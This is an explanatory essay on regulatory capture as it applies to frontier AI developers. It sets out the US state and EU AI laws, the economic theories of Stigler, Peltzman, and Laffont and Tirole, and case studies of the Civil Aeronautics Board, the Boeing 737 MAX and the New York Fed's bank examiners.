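# Regulatory capture and the relationship between frontier AI developers and their overseers

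## Who oversees frontier AI developers, and what counts as regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence on those who make or enforce policy leads to policy outcomes against the public interest. Scholars usually trace the theory to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation because it keeps newcomers out of their market. Later writers extended the idea to industries that get weak rules or avoid rules altogether.

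Accusations of regulatory capture now come up often in arguments about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google). Some critics accuse these companies of wanting strict licensing so that smaller rivals cannot compete. Others accuse them of talking governments out of regulating. In July 2026, Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed an AI safety law and blamed the lack of a federal one on politicians who "are captive to special interests", according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Judging such accusations requires some knowledge of who is supposed to oversee the companies and what powers those overseers have.

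### Who does the checking

Four groups oversee frontier AI developers: legislatures and executive branches, regulators, government testing bodies, and outside evaluators. They differ mostly in what they can require from developers and what they can only request.

Legislatures and heads of government have the widest powers because they write the duties that everyone else enforces. They can also summon witnesses and documents, though they seldom examine a model themselves. Governors have strongly influenced the American laws. Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Kathy Hochul of New York signed her state's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March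 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Regulators apply the law to particular companies. The strongest is the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a company for refusing to provide information or access, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Office began using these powers within weeks. One set of requests covered safety, security and outside testing, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European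 Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

American state regulators have much weaker powers. Under California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the state's Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports, but only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. Illinois similarly divides the work between its emergency management agency and its Attorney General. New York has given the job to an office in its Department of Financial Services. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, that office can write further reporting rules, and the developers pay its running costs. None of the three state laws lets a regulator test a model or stop a release because of test results.

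Government bodies test AI models, but they began by relying on developers' consent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, both look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. Neither had a legal right to demand a model when it was set up. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the US body's first early-access agreements voluntarily in August 2024.

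Outside evaluators are organisations separate from both developer and state, such as the American nonprofit METR, that test models or check a developer's safety practices. They have no powers of their own, so their access depends on an agreement with the company, even for embedded evaluators, who have continuing, employee-like access inside it. A legislature can require companies to grant access, as Illinois has done. From 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and to hand over, unredacted, all materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

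The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. It cannot tie the payment to the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying to protect its secrets. The auditor determines whether the company has complied with the Act's rules on safety planning and disclosure, which include following its own published plan. The required audit report does not have to assess whether the plan is any good.

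### What the laws require in December 2026

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 share most of their wording. Each defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), counting later fine-tuning. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. All three laws aim at "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

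- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user

The EU AI Act applies more broadly. It places basic duties on providers of general-purpose models and additional duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

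| Law | Dates | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 Jan 2026 | Frontier developers; most duties fall on large ones | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1m per violation |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 Sept 2026; in force 1 Jan 2027; state criteria due by 1 Jan 2028 | Auditors that want state designation | Show competence and independence; report yearly | No fines; an auditor can lose its designation |
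| New York RAISE Act | In force 1 Jan 2027 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, without the whistleblower rules; report incidents within 72 hours; file an ownership statement every two years | $1m, then $3m per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force 1 Jan 2027; framework and audits from 1 Jan 2028 | As SB 53 | As SB 53; report incidents within 72 hours; file an ownership statement yearly; pass to the state and publish a yearly independent audit | $1m, then $3m per later violation |
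| EU AI Act | Duties since 2 Aug 2025; enforceable since 2 Aug 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for systemic risk | Keep technical documentation; respect copyright; summarise training data. For systemic risk: test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

None of these is an approval regime, which would require a model to pass tests before release. The state laws on developers are transparency laws. A company must publish its plan for dealing with catastrophic risk, and it can be penalised for breaking that plan or making misleading statements about it. New York and Illinois do forbid a large developer to operate without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not safety.

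SB 813 imposes no duty on developers. The bill expressly lets companies choose not to hire one of the "independent verification organizations" that the state will designate (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), and its sponsor describes the framework as voluntary (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). A developer might still hire one because, if someone later sues over harm from its system, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. That makes Illinois the only one of the three states with a frontier law to require an outside audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

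The maximum fines differ widely. Under the formula in the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million. A first violation in New York or Illinois would cost it at most $1 million, or 0.01% of its revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, but the state fines alone seem unlikely to change the plans of a company that size. Bad publicity or the prospect of lawsuits might have more effect.

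Outsiders will also find it hard to tell how well the state laws work. All three exempt incident reports from public-records requests and let developers redact their published documents for reasons that include protecting trade secrets. The public will instead get anonymised, aggregated figures, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. There are decent security reasons for these limits, but they will leave people with little evidence for checking whether a regulator is going easy on a company.

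### When influence becomes capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through a particular mechanism. Either the outcome or the influence can occur without the other.

Lobbying alone does not amount to regulatory capture. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois audit bill. If yearly audits make the public safer, the companies lobbied for a good law, and their private reasons for doing so don't make it capture. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation desirable, because regulators need technical knowledge that the companies hold.

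Bad policy alone does not establish capture. Under the California, New York and Illinois laws, the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and that a thief would need to run the model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, unless another part of the definition applies. A foreign spy service could therefore steal a company's most dangerous model, and the company could have no duty under these laws to report it until somebody was hurt. That looks like a serious gap, but it may be due to copying as much as to lobbying, since New York and Illinois took California's definition nearly word for word. The original drafters may simply have written the clause too narrowly by mistake. The gap would be evidence of capture if someone traced the wording to industry pressure.

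Captured policy can be too strict or too weak. In Stigler's version, the rules are too strict, at least for rivals, as when an established developer backs a costly licensing test that it can easily afford and a start-up cannot. Capture can also produce rules too weak to protect anyone, or exemptions written to fit particular companies. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about weak or missing regulation. Capture can also affect enforcement, as when a government passes a sound law but never opens investigations under it.

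Some scholars define capture more broadly. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), described it as the process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". That definition covers nearly every lobbied law, including good ones, so it doesn't help distinguish the cases that matter. But it usefully allows for special interests other than the regulated industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, among them lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. A rule against AI legal advice that protected lawyers' fees at their clients' expense could meet both parts of the narrower definition, with the legal profession as the industry exerting the influence.

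New York's RAISE Act shows how hard the two-part test is to apply. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the version Hochul approved requires less of developers than the one the legislature passed, and that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Hochul's stated reason was that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Both accounts may be true. Industry influence seems likely, but the timing does not establish how much of the change it caused.

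Even if industry influence caused all of the weakening in the bill, a claim of capture would still have to show that the public came off worse. Someone who cares most about preventing disasters will probably think it did, while someone who wants companies to face the same rules in New York as in California may prefer the weaker text. Wei and colleagues found this kind of disagreement among their interviewees, who named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Nearly all of them included preventing harm, but they split over goals such as innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty.

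The same difficulty applies to Pritzker's remark about Washington. Supporting it would require evidence of who influenced whom and an argument that a federal law would have served the public better than none. People who oppose such a law reject that argument.

A partial way around the problem is to judge a law by its own declared purpose. The New York legislature wrote in the RAISE Act that the government and the public need "timely and accurate information" from developers. If lobbying later led to an amendment that let companies report late or vaguely, a critic could call that capture without first defining the public interest. The method's weakness is that an industry with enough influence could have shaped the declared purpose too.

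## Why would a regulator come to serve the industry it regulates?

For much of the twentieth century, most economists would not have expected a regulator to serve the industry it regulates. They thought of regulation as the work of a well-meaning planner who steps in where markets fail, for instance when a monopolist overcharges or a factory pollutes its neighbours' air. *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, traces this public-interest view to the British economist Cecil Pigou. People who hold it tend to explain a bad rule as a mistake that better information or better officials could correct.

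Evidence against the public-interest view began to appear in the 1960s. In 1962, George Stigler and Claire Friedland studied the regulation of American electric utilities and found no sign that it had lowered prices for consumers. Peltzman, an economist and former student of Stigler's, writes that such work turned the public-interest view into an account of what regulators ought to do. Economists still had to explain why governments keep regulation that fails at its stated purpose.

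### Why industries want regulation and politicians supply it

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. Industries want it because the state can compel people, a power companies lack. Politicians supply it in return for support. His thesis was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works to the industry's benefit.

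Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter its market rather than cash, because cash attracts newcomers who want a share of it. His example was the American system of oil import quotas, which he said cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have looked just as attractive to the industry, but the existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refiner. Industries also ask the state to hold back substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine, or to fix prices that the companies could not maintain on their own.

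Critics who accuse AI companies of wanting licensing argue that a licence would be a barrier to entry, because its cost would burden newcomers more than established firms.

Politicians need votes and resources, and an industry can offer both. It can donate money, raise funds, find jobs for party workers and campaign among its own employees. But consumers have far more votes than oil refiners, so it isn't obvious why a politician would side with the refiners.

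Stigler's explanation drew on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a small group have more reason to organise because each has more at stake. The import quotas' $5 billion cost came to about $25 for each of the roughly 200 million Americans of the time. Few people would spend an evening learning about import quotas to save $25, and anyone who did campaign against them would share the benefit with everyone who didn't. A refiner with millions of dollars at stake, however, will hire a lobbyist. A politician who votes for the quotas therefore gains the refiners' support and loses very little from everybody else.

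Olson's argument suggests that capture is likely in frontier AI, because a handful of developers face a public of billions. But it applies equally to lawyers and other relatively small groups whose income AI threatens, and they may want the opposite of what the developers want.

The largest firm does not always benefit most from regulation. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler explained that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. He also listed other things that make regulation less profitable for an industry, including delays and the need to accommodate outsiders.

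### Did railways write the rules for lorries?

Stigler tested the theory on American limits on the weight of lorries, which every state had by the early 1930s. Railways were losing freight to lorries, mostly on short routes. If railways influenced the limits, states with short rail journeys should have had stricter ones. Farmers owned nearly a million lorries and wanted to load them heavily, so states with many farm lorries should have had looser limits. Stigler also allowed for a reason that had nothing to do with either lobby, which was that heavy lorries damage poor roads. His equation was:

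weight limit = a + b × (farm lorries per 1,000 agricultural workers) + c × (average length of rail haul) + d × (share of highways with a high-quality surface)

For four-wheel lorries, all three factors were related to weight limits in the direction Stigler expected, and together accounted for about half of the variation among the 48 states. An average rail haul 100 miles longer went with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel lorries, the same factors accounted for only about a quarter of the variation, and road quality was not statistically significant, although Stigler wrote that all three factors were.

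A legislature acting in the public interest might have produced much the same pattern. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, report this alternative explanation from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Thinly populated states have longer rail journeys and fewer people for a heavy lorry to endanger. Their legislators could have set high weight limits just because fewer people were at risk, without any influence from the railways.

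Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. The same load does the same damage to the road in both cases, and population density doesn't explain the different limits. This is better evidence of railway influence than the regression, though it comes from only two states.

Stigler's other test concerned occupational licensing. He expected states to license an occupation earlier where it had more members and where more of them lived in cities, since both would help its members organise. He admitted that the results were "not robust", and more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant.

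### Why capture is usually partial

Peltzman showed in 1976 why a politician would not give producers everything they ask for, even if they are much better organised than consumers. In his model, as Carrigan and Coglianese describe it, a regulator looks for the outcome that brings the most political support from all the groups with an interest in it. Consumers may be badly organised, but some will notice a large enough price rise.

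Suppose, for example, that a product costs $20 to make, and that buyers would take 100 units if it were free and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. A monopolist would charge $60 and earn a profit of $1,600. Cutting the price to $55 would reduce that profit by only $25, because profits change very little near their peak, but it would make consumers $212.50 better off, including both existing buyers' savings and new buyers' gains. Even a politician who cared five times as much about a producer's dollar as about a consumer's would want the cut. That politician would choose a price of about $55.60, well above the $20 that competition would produce but below the $60 that the industry wants.

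Capture is therefore a matter of degree, and a regulator who sometimes rules against an industry may still be partly captured. The theory also becomes harder to test, because almost any outcome between the industry's ideal and the public's could fit some set of political weights. A researcher has to determine the weights before looking at the result.

Peltzman further corrected Stigler's theory in ProMarket in 2021, arguing that industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist new regulation. They have learned how to deal with existing institutions and don't want to lose that investment. Once the regulation exists, though, they usually play a large part in how it operates. If he is right, a company that opposes a bill may still influence the agency the bill creates.

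### The price of an official's silence

Stigler said little about the difference between the politicians who write laws and the officials who apply them, which matters because the officials usually know more. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; published as a journal article in 1991) models this gap in knowledge with three levels: Congress, a regulatory agency and a firm.

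The firm is a monopoly whose costs may be inherently low or high. Congress decides what to pay it, but sees only what the firm finally spends. A low-cost firm can therefore pretend to be a high-cost one, make less effort to save money and keep the difference. The agency sometimes discovers the truth, and can then either prove it to Congress or claim to have found nothing, but it can't forge evidence. Congress can't tell whether an agency that reports nothing is hiding evidence or failed to find any.

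Only the low-cost firm has a reason to reward the agency for staying silent about its costs, since a high-cost firm loses nothing when the agency reports its costs truthfully. Laffont and Tirole think cash bribes are rare and hopes of a later job are more common. These hopes are an effect of the revolving door, the movement of staff between an industry and the bodies that oversee it. A firm can also offer friendship, refrain from criticising the agency in public, or support politicians who have influence over it.

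All of these are inefficient ways to reward someone. A dollar that the firm spends gives the official less than a dollar's worth of benefit, because the job may never come or the arrangement may break the law. Three quantities then determine whether the firm can buy silence:

- G is the firm's gain if the official stays silent.
- k is the share of the firm's spending that reaches the official as a benefit.
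- R is how much better off the official is for reporting than for staying silent.

To persuade the official, the firm must offer a benefit worth at least R. Since only a share k gets through, that costs the firm R/k. Buying silence is profitable if R/k is less than G. To prevent it, Congress has to make R/k at least as large as G, which means:

R ≥ k × G

The official's reward for reporting must be at least k times the firm's gain from silence, where k is the share of a side benefit that reaches the official. Laffont and Tirole write the same condition with the firm paying $(1 + λ) for each dollar of benefit the official receives, so k = 1/(1 + λ).

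Suppose a government tester finds a flaw that would delay a frontier AI model, costing its developer $100 million. The developer can make it known that it hires people who help it, and 20 cents of every dollar it spends this way reaches the tester as better job prospects. For the tester to report the flaw, the reward for reporting must be worth at least $20 million. If it were worth only $15 million, the developer could match it by spending $75 million and still come out $25 million ahead.

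No government will pay a tester $20 million for a report. A penalty for hiding evidence could replace the reward, since all that matters is how much better off the tester is reporting than staying silent, but it would have to be very large if hidden evidence was rarely discovered. If the chance of discovery were one in four, it would take a penalty worth $80 million to deter a tester who weighed only the expected loss. Punishing everyone who reports nothing would be easier, but it would also punish testers who had found nothing.

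The condition leaves two other things to change, the gain and the share that gets through:

| Case | Firm's gain from silence | Share reaching the official | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100m | 20% | $20m |
| Cut the stake | $40m | 20% | $8m |
| Block most of the transfer | $100m | 5% | $5m |
| Do both | $40m | 5% | $2m |

Laffont and Tirole emphasise reducing what a firm stands to gain from capture. In their model, Congress pays a supposedly high-cost firm something closer to its actual expenses, so that a low-cost firm gains less by posing as one. But a firm that gets its expenses back has less reason to reduce them, so it produces less and charges more. The public bears that loss even if nobody ever tries to buy an official's silence, because Congress must guard against the possibility.

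The model takes k as given, so the idea of blocking the transfer is inferred from the condition. Laffont and Tirole do say that ethics laws affect k. They also warn that limiting officials' later jobs has drawbacks where industries compete for a small pool of skilled managers, as frontier developers do for AI researchers. The later section on what makes capture less likely covers further problems with such safeguards in practice.

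The numbers in the table assume that k is fixed, but it may vary. In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (1998) let the cost of a side deal depend on the size of the stake, the accuracy of the supervisor's information and the supervisor's dislike of risk. Halving the gain from silence might then reduce the necessary reward by more or less than half, so the direction of the advice seems more reliable than any particular dollar figure.

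In Laffont and Tirole's model, a group can use money to capture an agency only if it gains when Congress stays ignorant, because all the agency can sell is the hiding of evidence. Consumers who want more output at a lower price gain nothing from hidden evidence, however rich they are. This result is surprising because Stigler's account suggests that the group willing to pay the most should win.

Some opponents of the industry gain when Congress knows less about its costs, because Congress then settles for lower output, which suits people who live near a polluting factory. In the model, these residents and the factory's owners therefore both prefer that Congress not learn the true costs. If the factory must stay open, better organised residents can even raise its profits.

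The model's most doubtful assumption is that Congress wants what is best for the public, which Laffont and Tirole acknowledge is an oversimplification. In Stigler's account, the industry has already won over the legislators, so they would have little reason to reward an official for embarrassing it. The condition is more useful where the legislature wants the truth but an agency or auditor is vulnerable to capture.

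### Capture without payment

An honest official who would refuse any job offer can still end up serving the industry through information capture, in which the industry gains influence by controlling what overseers know. It can do this by withholding facts or, as Wagner (2010) described in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, by sending too many of them.

American agencies must consider everything that people submit about a proposed rule. Unlike appeal courts, which limit the length of lawyers' filings, agencies cannot limit the length of submissions, and their own staff must do the reading. A company with a large technical staff can therefore keep sending studies, comments, follow-up memoranda and requests to reconsider, each of which may be accurate and relevant.

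Other participants run out of money before industry does. A public-interest group has to hire experts to read the new material, while the dispute becomes too technical to explain to donors, and eventually the group drops out. The agency then hears only from industry, which is also the only side likely to sue if it dislikes the result. The final rule can shift even if officials concede only some points. Wagner adds that even officials who believe in their agency's mission may be relieved to let industry draft a rule, because that gets it finished sooner.

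In Wagner's account, companies can flood a regulator with information just by being thorough, without anyone planning it. Wagner traces the problem partly to reforms in the 1970s that opened government to the public in the belief that more information is better.

In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) looked for such imbalances in American rules on toxic air pollution. Before the agency published its proposals, industry groups had on average 170 times as many informal contacts with it as public-interest groups did, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Sen. Warren's Baseless Criticism of Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, which disputes a senator's use of the study. This difference in access doesn't by itself show how far the contacts changed the rules, since a regulator may need to ask factories many questions about their emissions.

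The three remedies for bought silence do little when a developer overloads officials with information, because there is no payment to block and the officials aren't holding anything back. Disclosure duties solve only part of the problem. The Illinois audit law guards against a developer withholding information, but not against one that sends ten times more than an auditor can read.

The legal scholar James Kwak proposed another route, cultural capture, in which an industry influences regulators through shared identity, social ties or the status of industry figures. Engstrom (2013) describes the general idea as an industry convincing regulators to think like it. Kwak developed it to explain why American financial regulators came to believe, before the 2008 crisis, that deregulation was good for the public.

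He identified three ways it can happen, which ProMarket summarises. Regulators are more likely to accept a position from someone they see as part of their own group, someone they regard as having higher status, or someone in their social circle. In AI, a government tester who trained as a machine-learning researcher might find a developer's engineers more convincing than a consumer lawyer, even when the lawyer has the better argument. The effect could be stronger if the engineers are also famous in the field and go to the same parties as the tester. The tester would not feel captured and could pass any check for conflicts of interest.

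Cultural capture is plausible but very hard to show. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, said that the difficult part of his work was distinguishing it from ideology. An official may favour light regulation because of friends in the industry, or may have believed in it all along and made those friends as a result. The official may also have listened to the engineers, and the engineers may have been right. Kwak conceded the problem in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), noting that every regulatory decision has more than enough possible causes.

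Timing might help distinguish cultural capture from ideology. Cultural capture would be the better explanation if officials' views moved towards the industry's after they began working closely with it, no new evidence had appeared, and similar officials without such contact did not change their minds. To check this, researchers would need records of what officials believed before the contact began, and these will often not exist.

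### What would count as proof

Critics of Stigler have easily found exceptions to his rule. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that businesses often oppose costly regulation and lose. Stigler's theory also failed to predict two changes in American policy. Within a few years of his article, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, removing the barriers to entry that industries were supposed to want, and had greatly expanded environmental regulation against industry's wishes.

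They partly defend him. He also wrote that large industries do not always get what they want, and his statistics measured degrees of influence instead of assuming total control. But they think he assumed that an industry's interests and the public's must conflict, when one rule can serve both. Licensing doctors, for example, may raise doctors' incomes and also protect patients from quacks.

Officials with good motives can behave in ways that look like capture. An agency that has dealt with a company for years and found it reliable may sensibly inspect it less often than a newcomer, but a rival will see this as favouritism. The number of inspections alone cannot show whether the agency is saving its staff for riskier firms or protecting a company it favours, so an observer would also have to check how the company performed.

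Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard University responded to such problems by setting a stricter standard of proof in their edited book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They require evidence that the industry meant to turn policy towards its own interests, that its actions plausibly caused the change, and that the policy moved away from the public interest as a result.

Stigler's regression on lorries does not meet this standard. It shows a pattern that railways would have liked, but not what they did to bring it about or what legislators would have decided without their influence. The rule in Texas and Louisiana comes closer, because it is hard to see any purpose for it other than protecting railways. Someone alleging capture would still need to look for evidence of lobbying, such as letters from the railways to the legislature, and show that shippers lost more than anyone gained.

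The requirement of intent is the most contestable part of Carpenter and Moss's standard, and Wei and colleagues do not include it in their definition. The flood of documents Wagner describes can distort a rule even when no one is trying to, and the regulators Kwak describes may be friends with people who have no plan to influence them. Neither case would count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard, although the public might be just as badly off.

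Their standard seems right for accusations against particular companies or officials, who may simply agree with each other. It is too strict for deciding whether to take precautions. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress adjusts the rules because an official could be tempted, without waiting for one to give in. A legislature can reasonably restrict job offers to officials, or limit the length of submissions, before anyone has proved that a job offer or a long submission changed a decision.

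## What does the record of other industries show?

Investigators have had decades to study older industries, so the evidence of capture in them is much better than the evidence on frontier AI. Four American cases are especially useful because each mainly involves one mechanism: control over who may enter a market, delegation of a regulator's work to the company, inspectors stationed inside the company, and the revolving door. Researchers and reporters examined these cases because they already suspected a problem, so the cases can show how capture happens but not how common it is.

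### An agency that kept new airlines out

From 1938, an airline needed a federal agency's permission to fly between American states. The agency, which became the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1940, confirmed the routes of the 16 large "trunk" airlines already operating. By the mid-1970s it had refused nearly a hundred petitions for new service and had let no new trunk airlines into the market.

Stigler used the Civil Aeronautics Board as one of his examples of regulation that served the industry. The Board refused to let new trunk airlines enter the market, and passengers seem to have paid higher fares as a result. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas didn't need the Board's permission, and they charged much less than the trunk airlines did for interstate flights of similar length. Good weather and busy routes may explain part of the difference in California.

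Congress meant the Board to protect airlines, which is the best argument against calling this capture. In 1938 railways still carried most passengers and freight, and supporters of the law thought a new industry needed protection and subsidy to develop, according to FindLaw (1998). But the argument for protecting a new industry weakens as the industry grows, and the Board was still refusing newcomers almost four decades later.

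The Board's own leaders helped end the system. In 1975 the Board's new chairman, John Robson, proposed an experiment in which airlines could start or stop some services freely. *40 Years of Airline Deregulation* (Keller, 2018) recounts that the results encouraged Congress to go further, and that President Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act on 24 October 1978. The Act also provided for abolishing the Board, which closed at the end of 1984.

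Capture can therefore be undone, even after 40 years. It was easier here because anyone could see the cost to the public by comparing fares inside California with fares elsewhere. The Board also mostly regulated routes and prices, which competition could determine instead. Congress could not have simply closed a captured safety regulator, because passengers would still have needed protection.

### Boeing employees as the government's inspectors

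The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. For more than 50 years, it has let manufacturers' employees do part of this work. Under the current system, a company sets up and pays a unit of employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA's own staff are supposed to check the riskiest and newest features.

Boeing's 737 MAX received approval through this system in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots, most of whom did not know the software existed.

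The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification work to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of 87 certification tasks, and by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In a survey Boeing ran that month, 39% of its employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure".

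Some of these employees knew things that the FAA needed to know. In 2013 one of them agreed with Boeing's plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, which would avoid stricter certification requirements and extra pilot training. In 2016 another raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but did not pass them on to the FAA. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator when MCAS activated wrongly, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but no rule required Boeing to share the simulator result.

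Laffont and Tirole's condition helps explain why this arrangement is risky. A company can reward its own employees directly, through salary, promotion and job security, so almost everything it spends on rewarding them reaches them (k is close to 1). The reward for reporting a problem would therefore have to be almost as large as the company's gain from silence.

The House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, blamed the crashes partly on "regulatory capture". Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* noted that Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan". But a later investigation ordered by the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee was also critical. The Senate committee's staff concluded that after the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the plane could fly again, Boeing improperly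 influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure.

By contrast, the Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the certification process and that the process was effective. The expert panel, appointed by the Transportation Secretary, counted the tasks differently, with 35 of 93 delegated at first, and said the number changed as the FAA gained confidence in the design. It also said the FAA had kept responsibility for approving the flight controls, including MCAS, through several years of review. If so, delegation can't fully explain what the FAA missed.

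The panel warned against dismantling delegation, citing a fall in the fatality rate of American airlines from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. These figures are weaker support than they look, since two large crashes made 1996 an unusually bad year and the rate excludes all 346 MAX deaths, which were on foreign airlines. Still, flying became much safer over a long period in which delegation was in use, so delegation doesn't always lead to disaster.

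The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* offers a way to reconcile the two accounts. The FAA, which was formally in charge of approving MCAS, followed its process but didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that Boeing's unit was not set up to make its members adequately independent.

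The Boeing case is strong evidence of information capture but weaker evidence that Boeing corrupted the FAA's decisions about how much to delegate. A small staff and growing technical complexity would also lead the agency to delegate more, and the FAA's Boeing office had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. Taking the approvals back from Boeing might not have helped much unless Boeing also had to disclose what its engineers knew.

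Penalties probably did little to change Boeing's incentives. The company paid $1.21 million to settle two cases over alleged pressure on its FAA-authorised employees, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Its gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion. Foreign regulators were a better check, since China, the EU and Canada all grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

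### Bank examiners with desks at the bank

Government inspectors can also become too close to the companies they inspect. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a regional arm of the US central bank, supervises some of the country's largest banks and used to place many of its examiners in the banks' offices. The finance professor David Beim told the Senate that the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked him after the 2008 financial crisis to study what had gone wrong (Beim 2014).

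Beim's interviews with staff suggested that many examiners had deferred too much to the banks. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark from his report, but he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

Friendship was only part of the problem. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) reports that examiners said it was demoralising when banks complained about them and their own managers didn't back them up. Some interviewees also blamed a lack of seniority and training. An examiner in that position could disagree with the bank completely and still decide it wasn't worth arguing.

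The New York Fed then hired more expert examiners. One of them, the lawyer Carmen Segarra, worked inside Goldman Sachs from November 2011 to May 2012 and secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, according to ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*. The New York Fed fired her after seven months. She sued, claiming her bosses had punished her for refusing to withdraw a negative finding about Goldman. A judge dismissed the case without deciding whether she was right, according to ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed*.

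The New York Fed said it had fired Segarra for unrelated reasons, and Goldman said her concerns were mistaken. Her recordings cover only one team at one bank. Jake Bernstein, the reporter who broke the story, told NPR's *Former Fed Bank Examiner Says Secret Tapes Show Fed Leniency* that being friendly helps examiners get the information they need from the bank, but that friendliness "can slide to deference". An outsider listening to a friendly meeting may not be able to tell whether that has happened.

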